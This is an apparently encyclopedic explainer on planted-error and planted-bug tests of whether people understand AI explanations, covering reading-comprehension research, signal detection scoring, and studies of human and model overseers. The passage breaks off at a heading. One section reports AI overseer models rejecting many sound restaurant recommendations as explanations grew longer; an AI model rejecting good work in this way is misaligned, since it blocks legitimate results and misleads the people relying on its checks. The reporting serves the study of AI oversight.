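# Planted errors and model bugs as tests of whether people understand AI explanations

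## What is a planted-error test, and where did it come from?

A planted-error test checks whether a person has understood an explanation. Experimenters deliberately put a flaw in the explanation and see whether the reader notices it. Psychologists began using the method in the 1970s to study how children and college students read ordinary prose. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use it on people who read explanations from or about AI systems, and they have added a related test in which the flaw is in the AI model instead of the text.

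Suppose a shopper asks a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, what an $80 jacket will cost after a 25% discount and 10% sales tax. The output runs as follows:

1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The discounted price is $80 − $20 = $60.
3. Sales tax is 10% of $80, which is $8.
4. The total is $60 + $8 = $68.

The arithmetic is all correct, but step 3 is wrong because the tax applies to the price the shopper actually pays. Ten percent of $60 is $6, so the jacket costs $66. Suppose the shopper reads the four lines and sincerely says that they make sense. We can't tell from that answer whether the shopper noticed the error. Someone who checked each sum but never asked what was being taxed would give the same answer as someone who skipped to the last line. Someone who noticed the oddity but assumed that sales tax works that way might give it too. But if a researcher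 wrote the error into step 3 deliberately, the researcher knows what there was to notice and can find out whether the shopper noticed it.

### Errors in explanations and bugs in models

"Explanation" here means any account, in words or pictures, that is supposed to help a person see why an answer is right or why a system produced its output. The jacket example is a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation afterwards, to account for the output of an already trained model. This is often a heat map over an image, with bright colors on the regions that influenced the output most. Researchers call this feature attribution because it scores each part of the input (each "feature") by its influence.

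A planted error is a flaw that experimenters deliberately put into an explanation so that they know where it is. The doctored step 3 is one, and a false statement added to an AI tutor's lesson would be another.

A planted bug is a defect that researchers deliberately train or build into a model. Usually they get the model to rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, researchers might add a small mark to the corner of every chest X-ray that shows pneumonia. A model trained on those images can score very well by using the mark instead of the lungs. The researchers then show people the model's outputs, with heat maps, and see whether anyone works out what the model depends on.

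A reader who misses a planted error has overlooked a flaw that was on the page, but a reader who misses a planted bug may have been given a heat map that never showed it. A poor result on a planted-bug test can therefore be the explanation's fault as much as the reader's. The flaw in such a test is in the model, so the explanation may be perfectly accurate, and an accurate explanation should reveal the bug.

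Researchers plant errors, rather than just asking people whether they understood, mostly because people's answers are a poor guide. An answer reports a feeling of understanding, and the answer alone doesn't show whether that feeling is accurate. Baker (1989), in *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader*, reviewed the research and concluded that adult readers are remarkably bad at judging how well they have grasped a text. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, gave people geoscience texts and compared what they believed they had understood with what they had actually understood. Readers were particularly poor at telling their better-understood topics from their worse ones when only some of the topics came with pictures, though prompting them to make their own sketches helped.

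Planting an error lets researchers know in advance what a reader should find. Some researchers use naturally occurring mistakes instead, but they must first find those mistakes and agree on them, and a reader who catches one they missed will appear to be wrong. With a planted error, researchers can also prepare a copy of the text without it. They need this comparison because a reader who objects to everything will catch every error. However, planted errors are somewhat artificial, since an experimenter invents them and they may not resemble the mistakes people meet outside the laboratory.

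### Contradictions in children's essays

The planted-error test began with a practical worry that readers who stop understanding a text without realizing it will keep reading instead of going back. Psychologists use the term "comprehension monitoring" for checking one's own understanding while reading. They couldn't observe it directly, so they planted problems in texts. They reasoned that such a problem disrupts comprehension, so a reader who is monitoring should notice it.

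Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, trace the technique to studies of the late 1970s, including a 1977 study by Ellen Markman. According to Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, Markman gave children instructions with something left out in that first attempt. A gap is a good way to test whether a child understands instructions, because anyone who tries to carry them out, or imagines doing so, should find it.

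Two years later, Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, had elementary school children judge essays with planted contradictions. Some contradictions were explicit, while others could be noticed only by drawing an inference. The children noticed the explicit ones more often, but even 12-year-olds accepted as comprehensible a sizable share of essays whose inconsistencies looked obvious to an adult.

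Markman could set aside some of the mundane explanations for this result. The children recalled the information well when asked about it, so they had not forgotten it. They had the logical capacity to draw the inferences, and they were generally not too shy to question the experimenter. In follow-up studies, Markman had children repeat the sentences to make sure they had both halves of the contradiction in mind at once, and warned them that there was a problem to find so they would look more carefully.

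Markman drew up a list from these findings of what a reader must do to notice an inconsistency. The reader has to take in and store the information, draw the inferences it calls for, bring the resulting statements back and keep them together in working memory (the small amount of material a person can hold in mind at once), and compare them. Children in third through sixth grade could do each of these things but did not do them unprompted.

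An item from a later children's test illustrates the list. *The Contributions of Language Skills and Comprehension Monitoring to Chinese Reading Comprehension* (2021) used very short stories, including one about a girl named Xiaoli whose favorite color is blue. She wears blue pants, blue shirts and blue shoes, but the story ends by saying that she likes to have everything purple. To object, a child must still remember the blue on reaching the purple, see that someone who prefers to dress in blue would not want everything purple, and compare the two. The test had six stories like this and three without a contradiction, and a child who said that a story made no sense earned another point for explaining why.

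In the jacket example, the reader similarly needs to remember the $60 from step 2, infer that the tax applies to it, and compare that with the $80 in step 3. But the inference also requires a fact about sales tax that appears nowhere in the four lines. A reader who doesn't know that fact could carry out every operation on Markman's list and find nothing wrong.

*Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, a 2015 study, notes that there is no consensus on which of the operations children fail at. One leading hypothesis is that the earlier statement is no longer available to the child when the later one appears, so even a child willing to revise would not notice the conflict.

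### College students and their repairs

Baker (1979), in *Comprehension monitoring*, tested college students to see whether adults grow out of this. Each student read six expository passages, each with one of three problems: a connecting word that did not fit the logic, an ambiguous reference, or a fact inconsistent with the rest. The students did not know about the problems and thought they were reading to prepare for discussion questions. After those questions, which made them recall the altered sections, Baker told them that the passages contained problems and asked them to find these, with permission to reread.

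The students correctly identified 38% of the planted confusions. By the time they answered, they knew that something was wrong and could look again, so the 38% measures how well they did when deliberately searching. Of the confusions they identified, they said they had noticed fewer than a quarter during the original reading. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in ten of the planted confusions was noticed at the time and later reported, although this estimate relies on the students' memory of what they had noticed.

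Baker used the recall task to find out what the students had done with the bad sentences, and many had repaired them. Baker and Anderson, whose own experiment two years later found that a warning made no difference, list the repairs. Students made an inference that removed the difficulty, reread, or looked ahead for clarification. Some decided that the problem was too trivial to bother with. Others gave the passage a meaning that its writer had not intended but that removed the problem. Students also reported faults that Baker had not planted. So a low score did not mean that a student had read passively. Many worked hard to make sense of the text, and in doing so resolved problems they might otherwise have reported.

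That should worry anyone who wants to use planted errors to test AI explanations. A shopper who knows how sales tax works may take step 3 for a slip, correct it mentally and not mention it. That shopper would be scored as missing the error despite fully understanding the jacket's price.

How often readers notice a planted error also depends on its type. In the 1979 study, students reported problems with a passage's main idea more often than problems with its details. In a 1985 experiment that Baker describes in the later review, passages adapted from college textbooks contained nonsense words, statements that contradicted common knowledge, and statements that contradicted each other. Students found the nonsense words most often and the internal contradictions least often. Baker's explanation is that readers judge a text by several standards, some of which take more work to apply than others.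 A reader can reject a nonsense word without reading the rest of the sentence, but may have to connect statements from distant parts of the text to notice a contradiction. Across the studies in the review, adults found about half of the planted errors on average, though what they were looking for varied a good deal.

### The illusion of knowing

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, studied the situation raised by the jacket example, in which a person misses the flaw and feels sure of having understood. Neither the children's misses nor the students' repairs show this directly. Glenberg and colleagues defined the illusion of knowing as missing a contradiction while rating one's own comprehension highly. Both parts are necessary, because a reader who misses a contradiction but admits to being lost is under no illusion.

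(Later psychologists have used the phrase more loosely. *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring*, a 2018 article, finds it applied to overconfidence in one's performance on a task and even to overconfidence about what one will remember. The 1982 definition is narrower and easier to test.)

In two preliminary studies, students read a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in visual perception. A passage near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied. In the first study, 22 of 24 readers said they were fairly or very certain that they understood that passage. In the second, the experimenters tried to spare readers embarrassment by telling them that some versions of the text were hard to follow, and interviewed them afterwards. This time 95% were confident, and none said in the interview that they had seen the contradiction and kept quiet. But the contradiction was subtle,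 and many of these readers had not felt sure of the earlier passages on which it depended.

The main experiment therefore made the task much easier. Ninety-four psychology students read short texts on the Black Death, currency devaluation, and politics in the media. The experimenters told them that a text could contain contradictions and asked them to search for them, then pointed out and explained two contradictions in a practice text. In the test, the contradictory sentences stood next to each other at the end of the text, and the whole text stayed in view. A detection counted only if the student wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained the conflict, which ruled out lucky guesses. Students then rated their understanding from 1 (very little understood) to 4 (understood very well), with 3 or 4 counting as high.

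Glenberg and colleagues had half the students read only the critical paragraph and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. Every student read one text without a planted contradiction and two with contradictions that were phrased differently. In the media text, for instance, the second-to-last sentence describes polls in which voters keep switching parties and candidates, and both versions of the last sentence contradict it equally. One version refers to "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". The word "this" presents the stability as something the reader already knows about, which linguists call given information. The other version says that confused citizens may stay out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information.

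| Length of text | Contradiction phrased as | Missed, out of 47 | Missed and rated comprehension high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given information | 5 | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New information | 15 | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given information | 17 | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New information | 29 | 24 (51%) |

The illusion rose from 6% of cases to 51%, and plain misses rose further, to 62%. The 62% figure is easy to overlook because the paper's discussion gives 51% as the share of contradictions that went unnoticed.

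Across all four conditions, students who caught the contradiction rated their comprehension high in 97 of 122 cases (80%), and students who missed it did so in 45 of 66 (68%). That difference is small, and it was even smaller in the hardest condition, where 16 of the 18 students who caught the contradiction and 24 of the 29 who missed it gave high ratings. An experimenter who had only the ratings would have had little idea which students had noticed the problem. This seems to me direct evidence that self-reported understanding needs to be checked against something else.

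(The last sentence above contains a slip and should read: "This is direct evidence that self-reported understanding needs something to check it against.")

Glenberg and colleagues considered some less interesting explanations for the pattern. One was that readers of the longer texts had become choosier about what to call a contradiction. They would then also have wrongly flagged fewer sound sentences, but on the texts with no planted contradiction they flagged the last two sentences slightly more often than readers of the short texts did, in 19% of cases against 15%. Another was that the longer texts bored some students, who missed everything, while the rest read properly. Most students would then have shown the illusion twice or not at all. Instead, 18 of the 47 readers of long texts never showed it, 23 showed it once and 6 showed it twice, almost exactly the spread to expect if each reader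 ran the same risk on each text.

Their own explanation of the phrasing effect is that readers try to fit each sentence onto what came before. When a sentence presents something as given, the reader looks for an earlier mention of it. "This stability" makes the reader look back for some stability, but the earlier text describes wildly fluctuating polls, so the reader notices the contradiction. When a sentence presents something as new, the reader has no earlier mention to look for. The reader attaches the new information to the nearest convenient idea, in this case the confused citizens who stay out of politics, and moves on without comparing the claim about stable opinions with the polls.

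On this account, length has a similar effect. Extra paragraphs give the reader more ideas to connect the last sentence to, many of which do not conflict with it. Glenberg and colleagues did not claim that this always happens. Their students expected a true-false quiz, which may have encouraged them to be satisfied when neighboring sentences fit together. Readers preparing for an essay exam might have formed a picture of the whole argument, and the introductory paragraphs could have helped them.

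If the account is right, the flaw in the jacket explanation is fairly hard to notice. Step 3 refers back to the $80, and a reader who looks for $80 finds it in step 1, though it is the wrong quantity. A chain of thought also tends to present each step as a new conclusion, with a "so" or a "thus", and Glenberg's students checked statements phrased that way least. A 1982 study of three short texts cannot settle whether readers of AI explanations behave the same way, so experiments would have to test that.

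This does not yet explain why readers feel confident, since a reader could fail to match two sentences and still feel unsure. Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a failed search for an earlier mention, rather than continually measuring their understanding. This takes almost no effort and works well enough on familiar subjects. They suggested that readers may be least able to detect their own ignorance in a new subject, because the warning signs depend on knowledge they do not yet have.

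## How is error spotting scored?

A reader can catch more planted errors by understanding the text better or just by objecting more often, and a count of caught errors doesn't distinguish between the two. Glenberg and colleagues faced the same problem, and had to check that readers of their longer texts had not just become stricter about what they called a contradiction.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It applies wherever someone makes a yes-or-no judgment on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or an X-ray shows a tumor. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on weight perception and its modern form to the early 1950s.

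### Two readers with the same score

Suppose that two readers, A and B, each see 100 flawed and 100 sound explanations, and that they either flag an explanation as flawed or let it pass. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Reader flags it | Reader lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed explanation | Hit (A: 90, B: 50) | Miss (A: 10, B: 50) |
| Sound explanation | False alarm (A: 50, B: 10) | Correct pass (A: 50, B: 90) |

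The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed explanations that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound explanations that the reader flags. Reader A has H = 0.90 and F = 0.50, while reader B has H = 0.50 and F = 0.10. The shares of flawed and sound explanations left unflagged are 1 − H and 1 − F, so they add no information.

Both readers judge 140 of the 200 explanations correctly, so both score 70%. But B misses five times as many errors as A and raises one-fifth as many false alarms. If the test had contained only flawed explanations, A would have scored almost twice as high as B. Wixted describes testing with only one kind of item as a surprisingly common mistake. Baker's college students scored 38% in 1979 on a test with this weakness. Every passage they read contained a problem, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with their score.

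### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every explanation arouses some suspicion in the reader. Even a sound one arouses a little, perhaps through an odd phrase or a step that has to be read twice. Flawed explanations arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for sound explanations and a second bell curve, with the same width but a higher average, for flawed ones. The reader sets a threshold and flags any explanation that arouses more suspicion than that.

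We can't observe the suspicion directly, but we can use H and F to work out where the line falls on each curve. The function z, which any spreadsheet can compute, converts each proportion into a position. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of a curve's width) from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

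If a reader flags 90% of flawed items, the line must lie 1.28 standard deviations below the middle of the flawed curve. If the same reader flags 50% of sound items, the line runs through the middle of the sound curve. The distance between the two middles is therefore 1.28. This distance is the reader's sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

A d' of 0 means that the reader can't tell flawed explanations from sound ones at all. The criterion, c, gives the position of the line relative to the point halfway between the curves:

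c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A negative c means a readiness to flag, and a positive c means that the reader wants more evidence first. For reader A, d' = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c = −0.64. For reader B, d' = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c = +0.64. On this analysis they are equally good at telling flawed explanations from sound ones and differ only in how much doubt they need before they speak up. (Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c. Wixted's entry does so in its tables but not in its main example, so it is worth checking which way round a published figure runs.)

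The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recall that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently, partly because some were more willing than others to call an image abnormal. Radiologists were then told to review all the images with a low threshold, and the positive ones again with a high threshold. More training in anatomy would not have addressed that part of the disagreement.

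Glenberg and colleagues did not report d', but their figures allow a rough calculation. Readers of single paragraphs caught 79% of the contradictions and flagged 15% of the sound endings, which gives a d' of about 1.8. Readers of three paragraphs caught 51% and flagged 19%, which gives about 0.9. The longer texts roughly halved sensitivity, which supports the authors' own check. A higher c does not necessarily mean that readers were more cautious. Here it rose from about 0.1 to 0.4, although readers of the longer texts flagged slightly more sound endings. It rose because c is measured from the halfway point between the two curves, which moved toward the sound curve when sensitivity fell.

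### Other ways to combine the two rates

Some researchers avoid bell curves and subtract F from H, which gives 0.40 for both readers. Others correct for guessing with (H − F) / (1 − F), which gives 0.80 for A and 0.44 for B. That formula assumes that a reader either sees the flaw or guesses. Wixted argues that any score built from a single pair of rates implies some theory of how people decide, even if researchers chose it to stay neutral. Whether A scores higher than B therefore depends on the theory assumed.

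A popular alternative is A', which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect performance. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is:

A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use the signal detection measure A' to grade the truthfulness of a movie recommender's explanations, counting a false statement about a film as a false alarm. A' doesn't require normal distributions and can still be calculated when someone catches every error. But a reader who flags almost everything, including all the flawed explanations and 99% of the sound ones, gets an A' of 0.75, halfway between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1). Stanislaw and Todorov report that specialists disagree about whether to use it.

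### When flawed explanations are rare

Experimenters usually plant errors in about half the items, because that gives the most information about both rates. Outside the laboratory, flaws may be much rarer. Suppose 2% of explanations are flawed, and A and B each read 1,000 explanations.

Reader A catches 18 of the 20 flawed explanations but also flags 490 of the 980 sound ones, so only about 3.5% of A's 508 flags are right. Reader B catches 10 and wrongly flags 98, so about 9% of B's flags are right. These figures assume that H and F stay the same when flaws become rare, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

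Which reader would be better to have? It depends on what the mistakes cost. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out the standard formula for the best threshold while modeling the operators of autonomous weapons. If right answers carry no cost or reward of their own, it reduces to:

β = (odds that an item is sound) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

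Here β is a likelihood ratio. The reader should flag an explanation if their level of suspicion is at least β times as likely with a flawed explanation as with a sound one. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d' gives the criterion.

When 2% of explanations are flawed, the odds that an explanation is sound are 98 to 2, or 49. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best β is 49, and the best criterion for a reader with a d' of 1.28 is about 3.0. That reader would flag almost nothing and would catch fewer than one flaw in a hundred. A neutral criterion (c = 0) corresponds to a β of 1, so it is best only when a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A catches eight more errors than B but raises 392 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra catch, so A is better only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

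So a strong readiness to report an error could be sensible in someone checking the dose of a dangerous drug, though it would be absurd in someone checking the price of a jacket.

### How many items a test needs

Estimates of d' from short tests are very unreliable. Suppose that a reader sees ten flawed and ten sound explanations and flags seven of the flawed ones and three of the sound ones. Then H = 0.7, F = 0.3 and d' is 1.05. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give an approximate formula for the variance of that estimate:

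variance = H(1 − H) / (N₁ × h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (N₂ × h₂²)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound items, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F). Here both heights are 0.348, and each of the formula's two terms is 0.174. The square root of their sum is 0.59, which is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.1 to 2.2, so the reader might have no ability to spot flaws or might be far better at it than A and B.

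Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, computed the exact distribution of such estimates. For studies that model individual people, Miller recommends at least 60 items of each kind if d' is likely to be below 2, and 100 to 200 of each if it is likely to be between 2 and 3. With 60 of each, the standard error in the example would drop to 0.24. But hardly anyone will read 120 long explanations carefully. Glenberg's students read three texts each. Studies of that size can compare groups, because the scatter partly averages out across people, but their estimates for any one reader are imprecise.

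Even with averaging, the formula fails on a perfect score, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. One repair adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. A reader with ten hits out of ten and one false alarm out of ten then has H = 10.5/11 and F = 1.5/11, so d' is 2.79. A more common repair adjusts only the perfect score, to 9.5 out of 10, which makes d' 2.93 for the same answers. Stanislaw and Todorov note that adding to every count may work better, but they use the more common repair in their own worked example, as do Suero and colleagues in their simulations.

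Both repairs limit how high a score can go, and the limit depends on the test's length. With eight items of each kind and only the extreme scores adjusted, nobody can score above 3.1, and in Miller's calculations readers with a true d' of 3 averaged 2.64. Miller also simulated 5,000 experiments in which one group had 20 items of each kind and another had 80. Everyone had the same true sensitivity, yet the group with the shorter test scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. Wixted says that many perfect scores usually mean the test was too easy or too short, and recommends fixing the test rather than adjusting the scores.

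### Confidence ratings and unequal curves

A rating scale gives several pairs of rates for each reader, rather than the single pair from answers of only "flawed" or "sound". Suppose a reader marks each explanation as sound, doubtful or flawed. If the experimenter counts only "flawed" as a flag, H might be 0.50 and F 0.10. If "doubtful" counts too, H might rise to 0.90 and F to 0.50. The first pair matches B's rates and the second matches A's, so A and B could be the same person at two levels of strictness.

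Plotting H against F for every possible position of the line gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it measures sensitivity without depending on where the reader draws the line. This area is also how often the reader would pick out the flawed explanation when shown one flawed and one sound. For A and B it is about 0.82. Researchers can run that side-by-side test directly, and the reader then needs no criterion because they just pick the more suspicious explanation. The drawback is that the test tells the reader there is a flaw to find.

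Ratings also let researchers check the assumption that the two bell curves have the same width, which they can't do with a single pair of rates. The assumption is often wrong. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalyzed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. The curve for target-present trials was about one and a half times as wide as the curve for target-absent trials. Ordinary d' was 29% to 36% higher than a version that allows for unequal widths, and it inflated the scores of the strictest responders most.

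That ratio comes from work on vision, so we can't assume it carries over to explanations. But planted errors probably do vary more than sound text does. For instance, a test that mixes nonsense words with internal contradictions will have some flaws that are obvious and others that readers barely notice. If the curve for flawed items is 1.5 times as wide, the corrected sensitivity is about 1.5 for reader A and 1.0 for reader B. The two readers looked identical before the correction, but the more cautious one is then worse.

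### Finding the right flaw

A hit shows only that the reader flagged a flawed explanation. Reader A also flags half the sound explanations, so in some of A's 90 hits, A may have objected to a part that was fine and missed the real flaw. To check, researchers ask readers what is wrong. A right-reason hit is one in which the reader also names or locates the planted flaw. Glenberg and colleagues counted only right-reason hits.

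Experimenters can also score whether readers identify the wrong step. The jacket explanation has four steps, so a reader who knows that exactly one is wrong has a 25% chance of guessing it. If the number of errors is unknown, each step can be a separate item, with its own chance of a hit or a false alarm. This gives four judgments per explanation, but they aren't independent, because the wrong tax in step 3 also makes the total in step 4 wrong. The experimenters need to decide beforehand whether a reader who objects only to the total has found the error.

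Right-reason scoring is stricter, but it gives no credit to someone who correctly senses that the tax is off and can't say why. False alarms also need checking, because a reader may object to something nobody planted and be right, which means the "sound" version had an error too.

### AI overseers that reject good work

Companies now use language models, as well as people, to read AI explanations and check another model's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five of these model overseers a planted-error test and scored it with signal detection theory. They worried that a long, diligent-sounding account of how an answer was reached would make an overseer more likely to approve bad answers.

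Each of the 19 tasks was a request for a restaurant that met several conditions, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and modest prices. The overseer saw the candidates, some excerpts from customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every condition or broke exactly one. It then accepted or rejected the recommendation. Chen and colleagues varied the explanation that came with the recommendation. Some recommendations had no explanation, some had a four-step summary, and some had a detailed discussion of each condition. The fullest version added a claim that the assistant had double-checked one condition, which in flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed. Reviews were labeled with the name of the restaurant they described in only half the trials. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

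The overseers were not lulled. Without restaurant names on the reviews or with them, they rejected between 99% and 100% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail, and 98% of those hits named the condition that the restaurant had actually failed. But several of them also rejected a great many good recommendations, and more of them as the account became more elaborate:

| Overseer | Reviews unnamed: no account | Reviews unnamed: fullest account | Reviews named: no account | Reviews named: fullest account |
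|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% | No clear trend | No clear trend |

*False-alarm rates in Chen and colleagues' experiment.*

Missing restaurant names in the reviews partly explain the highest false-alarm figures. Without the names, an overseer told to verify everything could not tell which restaurant a complaint was about, so rejecting the recommendation was not unreasonable. About 60% of the stated reasons for false alarms in those trials were of this kind, and none were once the names were included. The columns with named reviews are therefore the fairer test, and in them false alarms still rose steeply for three of the five models. In many of the remaining rejections, the overseer treated a condition as failed because no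 review confirmed it.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Qwen's false-alarm rate was 98% with the detailed account and 96% with the fullest one, which was longer. Chen and colleagues think the claims of verification cause the rise, since each gives the overseer one more thing to confirm. Qwen's confidence didn't help identify the wrong rejections, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for those and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

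Chen and colleagues conclude that the longer accounts shifted the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d'). With the reviews unnamed and all five models pooled, d' stayed between 2.25 and 2.68 while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Stanislaw and Todorov advise against pooling people whose sensitivity and criterion differ, and these models differed a lot. For Qwen alone, the published rates and criteria imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. That doesn't prove Qwen became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, because its hit rate was already at the ceiling, where the correction for perfect scores largely determines d'. To keep a d' of 2.2 at the higher false-alarm rate, Qwen would have had to miss only about one flaw in 20,000. It saw just 57 flawed recommendations in each condition, so the test was too easy to show whether its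 sensitivity fell or only its criterion shifted.

The experiment does establish that the fuller accounts led to many more rejections of good work and almost no extra catches. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for a batch with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 2% of recommendations were bad, that figure would be about 49 times as high, or more than 700, though the calculation rests on roughly four missed errors.

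The authors also note that the evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen, which limits what the near-perfect hit rates show. A confident account did not make these models ignore evidence in front of them, but the study leaves open whether such an account could hide an error they would have to search for. Results for AI overseers can also depend on their settings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, altered both sensitivity and criterion in models answering factual questions.

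### A shift that accuracy does not reveal

People's criteria can shift unnoticed in the same way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) take up a proposal by Langer, Baum and Schlicker to analyze human oversight of AI with signal detection theory. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some also got an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group got the tools for weighing the evidence but no recommendation.

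The groups differed significantly in their criterion, but not in overall accuracy or d'. People who worked alone were cautious about declaring a theme present, with a c of about 1.16 in the statistical model's baseline. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The tools without a recommendation made no significant difference. People with more knowledge of the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different.

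The result shows that an explanation can change how much evidence people require while their accuracy stays about the same. It doesn't show that recommendations make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes, because a hit in this experiment was a theme correctly found, not an error caught. The change in criterion was detectable across 290 people, but each person judged only 20 word sets, ten in training and ten in the test, so a modest change in sensitivity could easily have gone unnoticed.

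## Do people notice flawed reasoning in an AI's explanation?

People notice some flaws much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one AI explanation each and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69.0% said yes, and when it described something that wasn't there, 66.3% did. When it skipped a step the conclusion needed, only 39.4% reported an error. When nothing was wrong, 15.5% still reported one.

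The explanations were chains of thought about everyday moral questions. Each came with an image and a short description of a situation, and ended by judging the behavior acceptable or unacceptable. Park and colleagues chose this subject because they expected it to be hard for readers. Readers can't look up the right answer, and most already have an opinion, so they may miss a bad argument for a conclusion they like.

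### How Park and colleagues planted the errors

To see what the three kinds of error look like, take an invented example. An image shows a woman eating from a lunchbox with a colleague's name on it, and the text says that she didn't ask. A sound chain might run:

1. The woman is eating from a lunchbox labeled with someone else's name.
2. The text says that she did not have permission.
3. Eating someone's lunch without permission leaves them without a meal.
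4. What she did is unacceptable.

An omission might delete step 3, so that the chain reads smoothly but doesn't explain what is wrong with eating the lunch. A contradiction might change step 3 to say that she had permission, which conflicts with step 2. A hallucination, something an AI makes up, might add that the colleague is standing in the doorway looking upset, when the image shows nobody else.

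Park and colleagues began with sound chains of reasoning. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, wrote two for each of 400 situations, one for each possible verdict. A newer model, GPT-5.2, screened the chains for errors, and two annotators then read all 800. They agreed on 96.6% of them, and most of their disagreements were about whether a step was missing. So even people checking carefully found omissions harder to judge than other errors.

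To plant an error, the researchers had a model identify sentences that the verdict depended on. They then removed one, reversed its meaning or added an unsupported detail, and changed as little else as possible. A model checked that each altered chain contained the intended error and no other. Two annotators also reviewed a sample of 120 altered chains and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%.

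### What readers flagged

After reading a chain of reasoning, each person answered yes or no to whether it contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. The experiment measured detection directly, but nobody had to say what the error was, so a person could correctly answer yes for the wrong reason.

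The situations came from a collection in which human annotators had labeled each behavior acceptable or unacceptable. By design, half the chains reached the labeled verdict and half reached the opposite one. The table gives the flag rate for each half and the sensitivity (d') calculated from the two rates.

| Chain | All: flagged | All: d' | Verdict matched label: flagged | Verdict matched label: d' | Verdict opposed label: flagged | Verdict opposed label: d' |
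|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

*Flag rates in Park and colleagues' experiment.*

Across all readers, sensitivity to contradictions and hallucinations was about twice as high as sensitivity to omissions. But each person judged only one chain, so these group figures can't show how ability varies from person to person. A d' of 0.75 for omissions could mean that everyone has a weak ability to notice a missing step, or that 28% of people spot every omission while the rest have a 15.5% chance of flagging a chain, whether it is flawed or clean.

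Pooling also hides the effect of the verdict. When the verdict went against the label, people flagged more chains of every kind, including 27% of the clean ones. Such a verdict seems to have made people readier to object, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell bad reasoning from good, did not rise and may have fallen. Park and colleagues suggest that a user's disagreement with a verdict could serve as a signal to examine the reasoning more closely. These figures suggest that the signal would also lead people to inspect a lot of sound reasoning.

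The apparent fall in sensitivity is uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, the 4% false-alarm rate represents about four people, and three more false alarms would lower the d' for omissions from 1.3 to 1.0. Some of the false alarms are also defensible, because someone who thinks a chain has reached the wrong moral conclusion could reasonably suppose it must contain a logical error, even if they can't find it.

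### Trust and a confident tone

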